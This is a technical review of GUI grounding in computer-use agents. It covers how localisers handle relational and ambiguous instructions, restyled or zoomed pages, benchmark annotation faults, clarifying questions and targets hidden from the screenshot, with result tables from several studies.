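Each target has the same size and position under both instructions, so poor aim at small targets can't explain the drop. The three models are within 4 points of one another on ScreenSpot-v2 but differ by up to 31 points on relational instructions. UI-TARS-1.5 beats its base model by 4 points when the instruction names the target and trails it by 10 when it doesn't, as one would expect if the extra training mostly taught it to match names.

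The relational phrases are a weak point in the design, because few people would call a button labelled Submit "the button above Email", and a planner that can read the label doesn't need to. Agents need relational descriptions mainly for elements without a distinctive label, such as a plain icon or one of many Edit links in a table. The scores measure a skill that agents sometimes need, but they don't show how often agents miss because they lack it.

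The phrases can also be ambiguous. The software picks the landmark nearest to the target, but another button may be nearer to that landmark and in the same direction, so "above Email" could describe both. Wang and colleagues checked every item by hand and rejected ambiguous ones. However, the reviewers knew the intended answer because they also had to check the target's box, and this can make an ambiguous phrase look clear. No group of people took the test without seeing the answers, so there is no matched human score to compare with GTA1's 65.8%. People would presumably score much higher, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the phrasing.

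All three models have 7 billion parameters and share one base, and the team tested them only on web pages. The results may not apply to the strongest commercial models, which the team didn't test, and newer small models may do better. In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on web, mobile and desktop screens using several kinds of description. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 76.96% across descriptions by name, position and appearance, although its score on position alone could be lower.

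More models show a similar problem on desktop software. Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, chose one element in each of 100 Windows screenshots and produced about 17 valid descriptions of it, based on its appearance, its neighbours or the section it belongs to. They ran 12 models on these descriptions, then repeated the test on screenshots cropped around the target. In a separate test, they added typos, synonyms and paraphrases to the clearest descriptions. The table gives the share of clicks that missed the target for three of the models, including OpenAI's Operator agent.

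| Model | Varied descriptions | Same descriptions, cropped screenshot | Clearest descriptions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 33.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 46.8% | 4.8% |

The crop made all three models worse, which suggests that small size is not the main obstacle. This may be partly because a crop can cut off a heading or panel that the description mentions. The last column shows that rewording does little harm when a description is already clear. It can matter more on harder items, such as the OSWorld-G targets that Shi and colleagues described in four wordings.

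### Restyled and zoomed pages

A new colour scheme should make little difference to a localiser that relies on what an element does. Wang and colleagues rendered each of their 390 steps in four ways: the original page, a restyled page with a random visual theme and shuffled buttons, the page at 70% zoom, and the page with font sizes cut by up to a fifth. They then compared each model's result on the original page with its result on each changed version.

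Let b be the number of predictions that went from hit to miss, c the number that went from miss to hit, and n the number of pairs. Then:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

The flip rate measures how many outcomes changed in either direction. The net change measures the effect on average accuracy, where gains and losses cancel out. Testing three models on two kinds of instruction, with and without reasoning, gives 12 comparisons of 390 pairs each, so n is 4,680.

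| Rendering | Hit to miss | Miss to hit | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | −1.2 points |
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | −5.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | −0.7 points |

Restyling changed about one outcome in seven, although average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Zooming out changed slightly more outcomes, and twice as many got worse as got better. Zooming out caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy in 9 of the 12 comparisons, restyling in one, and smaller text in none.

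The paper's figures imply that, on direct instructions alone, restyling turned about 7% of previously successful clicks into misses. A user who relies on an agent for a particular task would notice this. If each click in a ten-click task carries that risk independently and the agent can't recover, a task that worked before a redesign would still work afterwards only about half the time, even if the redesign changed only the site's theme and the order of its buttons.

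Not every flip shows that a localiser misunderstood the page. Shuffling buttons can move a target into or out of a region where the model is less accurate, and any small change can flip a borderline answer. A control that shifts the same page by a few pixels would show how many flips occur without any restyling.

The harm from zooming also has two possible causes. Wang and colleagues argue that the models have memorised where elements sit at a fixed scale, and they describe clicks that landed where the target had been before the zoom. A 70% zoom also shrinks each target to about half its area, and localisers miss small targets more often. Both effects probably contribute.

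One case does look like word matching. In a blog report on these tests, Wang and colleagues show an example in which UI-TARS-1.5 was told to click "View Deal" for a specific flight. It clicked the right button on the original page, but at 70% zoom it clicked a fake "View Deal" button in an advertisement.

### Labels, invented positions and white rectangles

Wang and colleagues also sorted individual failures by type. They gave representative examples but published no counts, so it is unclear how common each type is.

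The simplest case of word matching is a click on a label instead of its field. For the instruction "Click on 'First Name' textbox", the model clicked the words "First Name" rather than the empty box beneath them. On many web forms this still works, because clicking a label puts the cursor in its field. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) reviewed clicks that fell outside the annotated box in ScreenSpot-v2 and judged that 14.4% of those on web screenshots would have had the intended effect. Some of these landed on labels, and others on duplicate links or another part of the same button.

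This scoring problem is too small to explain the relational drop. Yuan and colleagues found an equivalent element for only 1.3% of the Mind2Web steps they checked, and counting clicks on those elements as correct changed accuracy by at most 0.26 points. The 1.3% is an undercount because Mind2Web's saved pages lack most link addresses, but the undercount would have to be very large to explain a gap of 27 to 56 points.

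In other failures, a model identifies the right element but gives coordinates that don't match it. Asked to click "Notifications", one model correctly wrote that the option was in the left sidebar, just below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but clicked elsewhere. Another example follows the same pattern, although the team classes it as a misread direction. Asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", the model correctly named "Interactions", then clicked a link on the right. In both cases the written answer shows that the model had found the element, so the fault lies in turning that answer into coordinates.

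Models also act on goals that the instruction doesn't contain. For "Click on the button above 'May 17th 2023'", a model chose a grey heart-shaped button and explained that this would save a cooking activity to the user's favourites. Liu and colleagues describe a related failure in their own localiser, which sometimes treats prominent text on the screen, such as a placeholder or a menu item, as part of the user's instruction.

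Wang and colleagues call confusion between similar shapes the "white rectangle problem". Many controls are pale boxes near the top of the page, so a localiser that relies on shape and position can mistake one for another, such as the formula bar in Google Sheets for the browser's search bar. In one test item, the model was told to type "bed sheets queen" into a search box. It reported two search boxes and chose the one on the left, which was actually a light-coloured button with faint text.

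### Reasoning before the click

Two of the three models, UI-TARS-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, did better on relational instructions when asked to write out their reasoning before clicking. UI-TARS-1.5 scored 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones without reasoning, and 48.7 points lower with it. This suggests that the screenshots contained enough information to find at least some of the targets, and that the models failed to use it when they answered immediately.

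GTA1 did worse with reasoning on both direct and relational instructions, possibly because the format was unfamiliar. It was trained with bare coordinates and has no reasoning prompt of its own, so Wang and colleagues adapted one from UI-TARS-1.5. They leave open whether the output format or the reward training caused the decline.

Reasoning can also cause errors on easy items. When asked to click the "Verizon" image, a model wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details section, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen. A developer could limit such errors by turning reasoning on only when a description depends on another element.

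### Training on varied pages

If localisers fail because their training pages look too much alike, more varied pages should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5 on restyled, zoomed and small-text versions of pages from Mind2Web's training set. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. At rank 8, only 0.042% of the parameters were trainable.

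None of the fine-tuned versions improved on average. Before training, the model hit 63.3% of targets on the original pages, averaged over both kinds of instruction. It hit 63.1% after training on 6,500 varied examples, 62.9% after one pass through about 25,000, and 61.4% after three passes through the larger set. On zoomed pages with direct instructions, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, although the training data included zoomed pages. Training on a mix of 25,000 examples from existing datasets also gave 62.9%.

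The evidence that this training failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Each average covers 1,560 answers, so the fall from 63.3% to 63.1% is about three answers. The clear decline came from the version that went through the data three times, so repetition may have done more damage than the amount of data. Training on the larger set also lowered the model's score on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues claim only that this common, cheap recipe didn't solve the problem, not that training can't.

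They are more speculative about why the models fail. They suggest that image patches carry too little information about how elements relate to one another, that the models encode position too coarsely, or that the training data contains too few relational examples. They also suggest that standard supervised training rewards a model for writing the right coordinates without directly teaching it spatial relations. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these possibilities.

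They also suggest that supervised training on interfaces weakens spatial reasoning and that reward training restores it, because relational accuracy falls from 45.0% in the base model to 35.0% in UI-TARS-1.5 and rises to 65.8% in GTA1. But the three models also differ in their training data, and there is only one model at each stage. It is also disputed whether relations are the main difficulty. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) traces most misses on relational descriptions to clicks that land on neither of the two candidate elements.

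### Training against the likely mistake

Zhang and colleagues had more success with training examples that include the wrong element as well as the right one. They ran two localisers on a public training set and kept items where both clicked the same wrong element. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to confirm that the annotated target was right and the element both had clicked was wrong. This left 4,292 pairs of a target and a distractor (the wrong element), and the team added the same number of ordinary examples.

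During training, the model gives each region of the screen a score, S, based on how strongly its attention links that region to the instruction. One part of the training penalty compares the target with its distractor:

penalty = log(1 + exp(0.3 + S(distractor) − S(target)))

The penalty is about 0.60 if the target scores 0.5 higher than the distractor, and about 1.17 if the distractor scores 0.5 higher. Training therefore raises the target's score relative to the distractor's. A second part compares the target with several high-scoring regions at once, and the usual penalty for wrong coordinates still applies.

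The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's results on ScreenSpot-Pro for each version of the training. The last column is the remainder, mostly clicks on the background.

| Training | Hits | Clicks on a wrong element | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Random examples, coordinates only | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| Selected examples, coordinates only | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% |
| Selected examples with the comparison penalties | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |

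Ordinary fine-tuning on random examples accounts for 5.2 of the 11.3 points gained, though part of that 5.2 may come from the untrained model's different prompt and coordinate format. The comparison penalties added 3.6 points. This training also used LoRA, at the higher rank of 64, so the failure on varied pages doesn't show that LoRA is unsuitable for localisers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their model on the relational instructions from *GUI-Perturbed*, so the gain may not carry over to those instructions.

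Most of the gain came from a drop in other misses, although the team designed the training to stop clicks on wrong elements. Wrong-element clicks fell by 3.5 points, about a tenth of their original level, while other misses fell by 7.8 points.

Checking several candidate answers removed more of these errors. ReClick, which the team applies after training, has the model look again at three enlarged crops, one around its first click and two around other high-scoring regions. It then compares the four resulting points by how likely each one looks in the other views and how close it is to the other points. This raised accuracy to 72.4% and cut the share of clicks that landed on the wrong element from 30.3% to 25.9%.

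## Descriptions that fit several elements

Some wrong clicks begin in the description itself. If a page has twelve Edit links and the planner writes "click Edit", better aim can't help, and neither can comparing several candidate clicks, because all twelve links match equally well. When k elements fit a description and nothing in it favours one of them, the localiser can only guess:

chance of hitting the intended element = 1 / k

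When the planner's description fits twelve links equally well, the localiser has about an 8% chance of picking the right one, however good it is. A better model could overcome poor aim or misreading, but it cannot recover information that the planner left out.

Screens often contain several elements that could fit the same description. Khan and Khan (2026), in *Rank, Don't Regress*, collected 304 instructions for Urdu mobile news sites. In 64 of them (21%), another clickable element had the same text as the target, although a typical screen had only about 25 clickable elements. Accuracy also rises by several points when researchers rewrite the description but keep the same model, screenshot and target. It is less clear how often planners write ambiguous descriptions in real use, because test authors usually remove ambiguous items before running any models.

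### Four kinds of ambiguity

Duplicate labels are the most familiar kind of ambiguity. A table may have a Delete button in every row, and a news site may show the same headline under its top stories and again in a list. Khan and Khan trained a small text model to choose from a list of the page's clickable elements, without seeing the screenshot. When the instruction quoted the target's full text, the model chose correctly 80.6% of the time, and in most of its errors it chose the wrong duplicate. Adding each element's position and size raised this to 86.5%. Nothing in the instruction identified the intended copy, so the model had presumably learned where the annotated copy tends to be, which may not hold on other pages. On a separate group of sites used to check the model during training, adding position and size lowered overall accuracy from 68.5% to 61.1%.

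Icons without text are ambiguous when they look alike. *HATS* (2026) gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder in one place and adds a contact in another. If one screen shows both, "click the plus icon" fits either. Hovering over an icon often brings up a label that would show which is which, but an ordinary screenshot doesn't include it.

The meaning of some words depends on what the speaker is looking at. In *ElderBench* (2026), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues collected phone requests from older adults, including "Add this number to the blacklist". If the call log shows eight numbers, "this number" could mean any of them unless one is open or highlighted.

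A description of purpose can fit several controls. "Go back" might mean the browser's back arrow or a "Back to results" link on the page. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) shows a test item with the instruction "add sources" in which two controls were plausible places to start, but only one counted as correct.

### One page with five Delete buttons

Suppose that a billing page lists five invoices, and each row has its own Delete button.

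| Section | Customer | Amount | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Acme | £120 | Delete |
| Drafts | Birch | £80 | Delete |
| Sent | Acme | £300 | Delete |
| Sent | Cedar | £95 | Delete |
| Sent | Acme | £450 | Delete |

The planner wants to delete the £450 invoice. Each detail it adds to the description rules out some of the other buttons.

| Description | Buttons that fit | Chance of a correct guess |
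|---|---|---|
| "Delete" | 5 | 20% |
| "Delete in the Acme row" | 3 | 33% |
| "Delete in the Acme row under Sent" | 2 | 50% |
| "Delete in the lower Acme row under Sent" | 1 | 100% |

Here the row name, section name and position identify one button only in combination. "Delete in the £450 row" would have been enough, because no other invoice has that amount. It is also safer than a position such as "the lower Acme row", which would refer to the wrong button if another Acme invoice appeared at the bottom of the list.

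A description can fit exactly one element and still be hard to follow. Khan and Khan included 101 instructions such as "the fourth link", and software checked that each had only one answer. UI-TARS-2B hit 4.0% of these targets and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 2.0%, while the trained text model chose correctly 49.5% of the time. Some of the difficulty may come from the test itself, because the software counted links in the order of the page's code, which can differ from their order on the screen, and a screenshot doesn't always show which text is a link.

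### Test items with several right answers

Ambiguity also distorts the scores that researchers use to compare localisers. If an instruction fits two buttons and the annotator drew a box around only one, a click on the other counts as a miss. Suppose that a share a of the items are ambiguous, each fits k elements, and a localiser with otherwise perfect accuracy chooses among them at random. Then:

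accuracy lost to ambiguity = a × (1 − 1/k)

If 4% of items each fit two buttons, the best localiser would score about 98%.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often test items have this fault. They drew 500 items from each of six tests, including their own VenusBench-GD, mixed them together and gave them to trained annotators without saying which test each item came from. They audited a seventh test, MMBench-GUI, separately. The annotators looked for three faults:

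- an inaccurate box, which is too large, too small or out of place by more than about 40% of the element's area
- an ambiguous reference, where the instruction reasonably fits several elements and only one counts as correct
- a semantic mismatch, where the box doesn't overlap any element that fits the instruction

| Test | Inaccurate box | Ambiguous reference | Semantic mismatch | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
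| ScreenSpot-v2 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| OSWorld-G | 9.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| UI-Vision | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| MMBench-GUI | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| CAGUI (Chinese Android apps) | 11.6% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 24.6% |
| VenusBench-GD | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Ambiguous references are too rare in these tests to explain most misses. If the 2.6% of OSWorld-G items that are ambiguous had two valid answers each, a localiser would lose about 1.3 points, but even GPT-6 Astra misses 13.3% of the targets. Zhang and colleagues also checked wrong-element clicks and found that few landed on an element that fitted the description.

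Inaccurate boxes are more common but affect scores less than their number suggests. The OS-Atlas developers made ScreenSpot-v2 to correct the original ScreenSpot, but the audit still found 10.8% of its items faulty. If every fault turned a good click into a miss, a localiser that always clicked the right element could score at most 89.2%, but GPT-6 Astra scores 97.88%. A box that is slightly too large or out of place usually still contains the middle of the element, so a click there counts as a hit.

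Annotation faults matter more when a localiser is close to perfect. GPT-6 Astra missed about 27 of the 1,272 items in ScreenSpot-v2. At the audited rates, the test would contain about 10 mismatched items and 10 ambiguous ones. If the model missed all of the mismatched items and half of the ambiguous ones, those errors would account for about 15 of its 27 misses. This estimate is rough because each rate comes from only four faulty items in the sample, but it suggests small differences between the best models on ScreenSpot-v2 mean little.

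Another limit of the audit is that Zhou and colleagues were comparing their own test with its competitors, although hiding the source of each item reduces the risk of bias. They cite a higher estimate from the developers of the UI-Ins localiser, who found annotation problems in about 23.3% of samples in existing datasets.

The low rates of ambiguity in these tests also reflect filtering, such as the uniqueness check on ScreenSpot-Pro's instructions. For VenusBench-GD, Zhou and colleagues ran five localisers and sent annotators the items on which the models gave the same wrong answer, because a shared error can reveal a faulty label.

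*UI-E2I-Synth* reports a manual check of machine-written instructions for 1,987 elements. Of these instructions, 17.3% had nothing to do with any element, and another 7.9% were unclear or ambiguous. The team then removed items with serious errors, which left 1,477. If all of the unclear instructions stayed in, they would make up about one in ten of the remaining items. A planner's descriptions also come from a model and usually get no human check, so ambiguity may be more common in a working agent than in the filtered tests.

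### How much the wording changes accuracy

Two tests describe the same or nearly the same targets in different wording. For MMBench-GUI, Wang and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 a screenshot with one element marked and had it write two kinds of instruction. Basic instructions describe the element's appearance and approximate position, while advanced ones describe its purpose without visual or positional terms, as in "Search some latest posts" for a search icon. People then reviewed the instructions to make sure each fit a single element. The final test has 1,787 instructions of each kind.

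OSWorld-G's rephrased instructions describe elements by shapes and landmarks instead of by functions that the reader has to recognise. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became a request to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar.

The table shows the scores that Liu and colleagues collected for four localisers on both tests. The MMBench-GUI columns give averages over six platforms, weighted by the number of items on each.

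| Localiser | MMBench-GUI, basic | MMBench-GUI, advanced | OSWorld-G, original | OSWorld-G, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 85.8% | 71.1% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.6% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| InnerZoom-4B | 93.9% | 81.3% | 64.7% | 73.1% |

Describing a target by its purpose instead of its appearance lowers these localisers' scores by 12.5 to 18.4 points. Rewriting OSWorld-G's instructions raises their scores by 7.6 to 8.7 points, more than some methods that train them to aim better do.

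Ambiguity probably explains only a small part of either difference. In the audit, 3.0% of MMBench-GUI items were ambiguous. Even if all of them were advanced instructions, they would make up 6% of that group, and a model choosing between two valid elements would miss about half of them, lowering accuracy by about 3 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from models not knowing what a control does. The drop is larger on desktop software than on phones. InnerZoom-4B loses 19.5 points on Windows and 9.3 on iOS, perhaps because desktop programs show more controls at once and have more specialised functions.

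If the planner recognises the filter button, it can describe the button's shape and position, so the localiser doesn't have to guess which element is meant or know the software.

### How people phrase requests

A planner can only pass on details it has, and people often leave them out. Zhan and colleagues asked 28 people aged 59 to 84 what they would want a phone agent to do, and collected 249 requests across 20 Android apps. They classed 12.85% of the requests as ambiguous references, which depend on what is on the screen. Another 38.15% lacked necessary details, and 19.28% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." In MobileWorld, a test of phone agents that they used for comparison, no instructions fell into the ambiguous or indirect categories.

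The team rewrote 100 requests as short, explicit actions and kept the apps and starting conditions the same, to separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the tasks. Two agents tried each version. The table gives the number of tasks the agents completed with the original and rewritten requests.

| Type of request | Requests | AutoGLM | Qwen3-VL-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 18 | 5 → 9 | 3 → 7 |
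| Hesitant or self-correcting | 12 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 5 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 → 12 | 5 → 9 |
| Ambiguous reference | 13 | 5 → 10 | 5 → 7 |
| Missing details | 38 | 16 → 23 | 10 → 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 → 61 | 23 → 46 |

Both overall gains are far too large to be due to chance. However, the agents also did better on rewritten versions of requests that were already clear, so some of the gain comes from shorter, more direct phrasing or from ordinary variation between runs. Ambiguous references account for only 5 of AutoGLM's 24 additional successes and 2 of Qwen3-VL-Flash's 23.

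AutoGLM's failures give less support to the idea that vague wording makes localisers miss. Zhan and colleagues examined all 63 of its failures on live-app tasks. They traced 57.1% to misunderstood requests or actions the agent could not perform, and 33.3% to planning or losing track of progress. Only two failures, or 3.2%, involved a misplaced tap or a malformed action. The division is not exact, because the first group includes vague references that AutoGLM resolved without enough evidence, and such mistakes can also make it tap the wrong element.

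### Fuller descriptions

The simplest remedy is to have a model improve the description before it goes to the localiser. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) gives a model the task and the screenshot and asks it to find the element to click, then rewrite the request to make that element easy to locate. The prompt suggests adding the element's location, colour, size, text or icon shape, and clarifying ambiguous terms.

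Other methods give this job to the localiser. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) has the model write two short phrases before it gives any coordinates. The first names the panel and a visible landmark, and the second names the control and a detail that distinguishes it from its neighbours. On the billing page, these might be "Sent section, below Cedar" and "Delete button, £450 row". In a later prompt, the model receives the screenshot with possible locations marked and a warning that they may be wrong. It then names the visible detail that would confirm the right one, or answers "UNCLEAR" if it sees nothing useful.

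*MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which the localiser learns during training to describe the target from several angles before it points. The report argues that this works better than general step-by-step reasoning. Shi and colleagues observe that existing methods mainly reward a localiser for clicking in the right place, not for describing elements correctly.

The planner's instructions can also rule out descriptions that a localiser can't use. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) requires every description to name a specific element visible on the screen, such as "Create Project button", and forbids phrases such as "opposite corner" or "somewhere below". This rule prevents vague descriptions but doesn't guarantee that only one element fits. On the billing page, "Delete button" would satisfy it and still fit five buttons. The planner also needs to check whether its description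 matches any other element.

Fuller descriptions can introduce mistakes, because the model that rewrites the request has to choose the target first. If it wrongly chooses the £300 invoice, it will precisely describe the wrong button, and even a perfect localiser will click it. The localiser doesn't have the original wording, so it can't correct the error.

Extra detail can also make an easy request harder, which *MEGA-GUI* (2025) calls the "curse of specificity". A localiser may easily connect "Save the document" with a floppy-disk icon because it has seen that pairing many times, but fail on a longer version of the request. The best description therefore depends partly on the localiser. *MEGA-GUI* also describes a localiser that had often seen a three-dot menu used for settings and kept clicking it even when the instruction clearly meant a gear icon.

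### Passing on the whole goal

Another option is to give the localiser the user's full request along with the description of the next step. If the user wrote "delete the £450 invoice I sent to Acme", a localiser that also receives "click Delete" has enough information to choose the right row. Some agents don't pass the request to the localiser. In the agent that *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* tested on OSWorld, the planner received the user's goal and the history of actions, but the localiser received only the instruction for the current step. An agent that uses one model for both jobs avoids this problem, because the model that chooses the point also has the goal as input.

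The full request can also mislead a localiser, because it often mentions things that matter only in later steps. If the request is "delete the £450 invoice and email Acme", a localiser might click an Email button when the current step is to delete the invoice. In the *GUI-Perturbed* tests, a model acted on a goal that its instruction didn't contain. Long requests may be especially likely to mislead models trained on short descriptions. A fair test would use the same screenshots and steps with and without the full request, and count both the ambiguities it resolves and the new errors it causes.

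The user's goal doesn't resolve the ambiguity if it leaves out the necessary detail. On the billing page, "Delete Acme's invoice" is as ambiguous as the planner's description, and the agent may be unable to tell which number "this number" refers to.

### Asking the user

When only the user knows the missing detail, the agent has to guess or ask. Several tests of phone agents now include clarifying questions. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 240 tasks across 25 apps, and 108 of them require the agent to ask something. The paper lists two other tests: Mobile-Bench-v2, which has 100 tasks with clarifying questions and scripted answers, and MobileWorld, which has 45 and uses a model to play the user.

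Sun and colleagues start from a complete list of what the user wants and then remove details. In one example, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. They write requests at four levels of clarity:

1. A detailed request gives all the requirements and the steps in the app.
2. A standard request gives all the requirements without the steps.
3. An incomplete request names the main item but omits the choices, as in "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app."
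4. An ambiguous request leaves out even the main item, as in "Order a hamburger meal."

A model given the full list answers the agent's questions. To prevent lucky guesses, the team chooses hidden preferences that differ from the app's defaults. For example, if the app adds a Coke by default, the user wants Coke Zero, so an agent that accepts the default fails.

The test also measures how much the agent learned by asking:

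information gain = missing details obtained through valid questions / details missing at the start

The incomplete request above lacks the drink and the ice preference, so an agent that asks only about the drink scores 0.5. Questions are invalid if they repeat something the user has already said, ask about details the agent should decide, offer no options, or seek permission for a routine step such as clicking a confirm button. A group of models judges the questions and the results, and Sun and colleagues report that the models' scores agree closely with human judgements.

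These rules suggest that, on the billing page, the agent should ask, "Acme has two sent invoices, for £300 and £450. Which one should I delete?" This gives the user a clear choice and asks only for something they know. "Which Delete button should I click?" would leave them to work out what the agent is looking at. If the user has already mentioned £450, the agent should not ask.

Agents also need a rule for when a question is worth interrupting the user. *CLEAT* (2026) studies this outside screen-based agents, in tasks such as travel planning and customer service. For comparison, it includes three rules under which the agent asks when a score passes a set limit. The scores measure how ambiguous the request is, how uncertain the agent is about the user's intent, and how much it expects to gain from asking. The expected gain takes into account how serious a mistake would be. With two Acme invoices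 and no other information, a guess has a 50% chance of deleting the wrong one. If repairing that mistake takes ten minutes, guessing loses five minutes on average, while a question takes thirty seconds to answer. If the agent only needs to open an invoice, a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, so it should try one.

A rule that the agent must ask when a description is ambiguous works only if the agent notices the ambiguity. A localiser that returns a single point doesn't show whether another element fitted the description equally well. The planner has to look for duplicates before requesting a click, or the agent may delete the wrong invoice without asking.

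## Targets that the screenshot does not show

A description can fit exactly one element, but that element may not be in the screenshot. Any point the localiser returns is then wrong, and neither better aim nor a clearer description can help.

The target may be further down the page, under a pop-up or inside a closed menu. Some buttons appear only while the pointer is over their row, and others stay inactive until a file finishes uploading. A notification can vanish before the agent takes its next screenshot.

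Some developers already write rules for these cases. The planner's prompt in *AutoGUIWorld* forbids acting on a covered element until a separate action, such as minimising the window in front, has revealed it. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to make agent training data from video tutorials, includes a localiser prompt warning that an open menu or dialog may already have closed.

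### How often the target is missing

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label the faults in runs by GPT-5.4-mini. One label covers cases where the correct action isn't visible until another action reveals it, such as opening a menu. The model applied this label to 67.1% of OSWorld tasks, against 27.5% for clicks that missed the intended element. On WebForge, a browser test, the figures were 8.0% for hidden operations and 70.0% for missed clicks. Desktop programs keep many commands in menus and ribbons, while web pages usually show their controls. The 67.1% probably overstates how often a target was missing from the screenshot, because the label also covers keyboard shortcuts and unusual ways of selecting things.

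*Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving seven models the same input that a localiser receives. The test used 218 steps collected from 55 Android apps. The target was visible in 26 of them, and in the other 192 the user had to swipe to reach it. The models chose the correct action 90.1% of the time when the target was visible and 42.9% when it needed a swipe. In 83.73% of the failed swipe cases, or almost half of all swipe cases, the model clicked a wrong element that was visible.

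Some of those clicks might have worked on a real phone, because the test requires a swipe even when up to 75% of the target is visible, and tapping a half-visible button often works. But the models chose correctly only 47.2% of the time even when less than a quarter of the target was showing. They also did worse with horizontal swipes (25.3%) than vertical ones (57.4%), perhaps because rows that scroll sideways often give little sign that they continue.

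Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Hagasu, to find the parts of a screen that scroll. Their software outlines these areas on the screenshot and adds a note to the agent's prompt about swiping. The average completion rate across nine agents rose from 64.8% to 82.7% on tasks that needed exploration. On single steps, correct swipes rose less, from 46.0% to 53.9%. An agent working through a whole task sees the outlines on every new screenshot, so it may have several chances to notice them.

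### Interactive GUI Grounding

*IGG* (Kim, Son and Oh, 2026) tests the whole sequence, from revealing the target to clicking it. Its benchmark, Interactive GUI Grounding, has 601 tasks in 16 web applications modelled on Gmail, VS Code, Figma and others. In each task the target starts hidden, inactive or impossible to tell from its neighbours. The instruction names the target without explaining how to reach it. For example, one instruction is "Click 'Reply' on Minji's message", but the Reply button appears only when the pointer is over the message.

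The agent can scroll, move the pointer, drag, wait or click, and can take up to eight actions per task. It succeeds when it clicks the element whose hidden identifier matches the target's. If it clicks something else, the click has its normal effect and the attempt continues. Because the software checks which element received the click, badly drawn boxes can't distort the score.

The table gives accuracy for each of the seven sub-types. The task counts follow from the paper's percentages.

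| Why the target is unavailable | Tasks | People | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the visible area | 167 | 93.3% | 86.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Looks like its neighbours until the pointer is over it | 89 | 100.0% | 86.5% | 22.5% | 27.0% |
| Inside a closed menu, tab or panel | 104 | 95.6% | 87.5% | 26.0% | 23.1% |
| Under a pop-up that can be closed | 53 | 88.9% | 98.1% | 56.6% | 54.7% |
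| Not yet active | 70 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| In a carousel or ticker that changes by itself | 58 | 97.8% | 37.9% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| Under an object that must be dragged away | 60 | 88.9% | 40.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 601 | 94.6% | 79.4% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

The human figures come from 15 people who each tried the same 21 tasks, three of each sub-type, and succeeded in 298 of 315 trials. People were limited to eight clicks and drags, while the models' limit also counted scrolling and hovering. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the models, but it is unlikely to explain much of the wide gap between people and the open models.

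Two of the seven sub-types, carousels and draggable covers, make up about a fifth of the tasks but account for 72 of GPT-5.5's 124 misses. On the other five sub-types together, it hit 89.2% of the targets.

Slowness may explain part of GPT-5.5's trouble with carousels. It spent about 135 seconds on each of these tasks, or roughly 21 seconds per action. If the carousel kept turning, the slide in the screenshot could be gone before the click arrived. GUI-Owl, a much weaker model overall, scored almost as well in about 14 seconds per task. Slow responses may help with inactive targets, because a button that needs a few seconds to become active may be ready by the next action even without a deliberate wait.

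In one of the draggable-cover tasks, a sticky note covers another note called "QA Checklist", and the agent has to move the top note without deleting anything. None of the three models tried to drag it. The two Qwen models each scrolled eight times, and GUI-Owl waited once and then scrolled seven times.

### Revealing the target and clicking it

To find out which stage fails, Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B different amounts of help with the same tasks.

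| Help given | What this means for the sticky-note task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The instruction names only the "QA Checklist" note | 30.8% |
| Type of action named | The model also learns that it needs to drag | 33.9% |
| Procedure described | The instruction says to drag the sticky note away first | 56.9% |
| Action performed | The test software moves the sticky note, and the model only clicks | 81.9% |

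Once the target was in view, the model hit it 81.9% of the time, so about three-quarters of its original misses arose before the final click. It missed the other 18.1% of the time through poor aim or a misread description, as a localiser can on any still screenshot. The pattern was weaker for GPT-5.4 Mini, whose accuracy rose from 72.4% to 90.4% when the software revealed the target.

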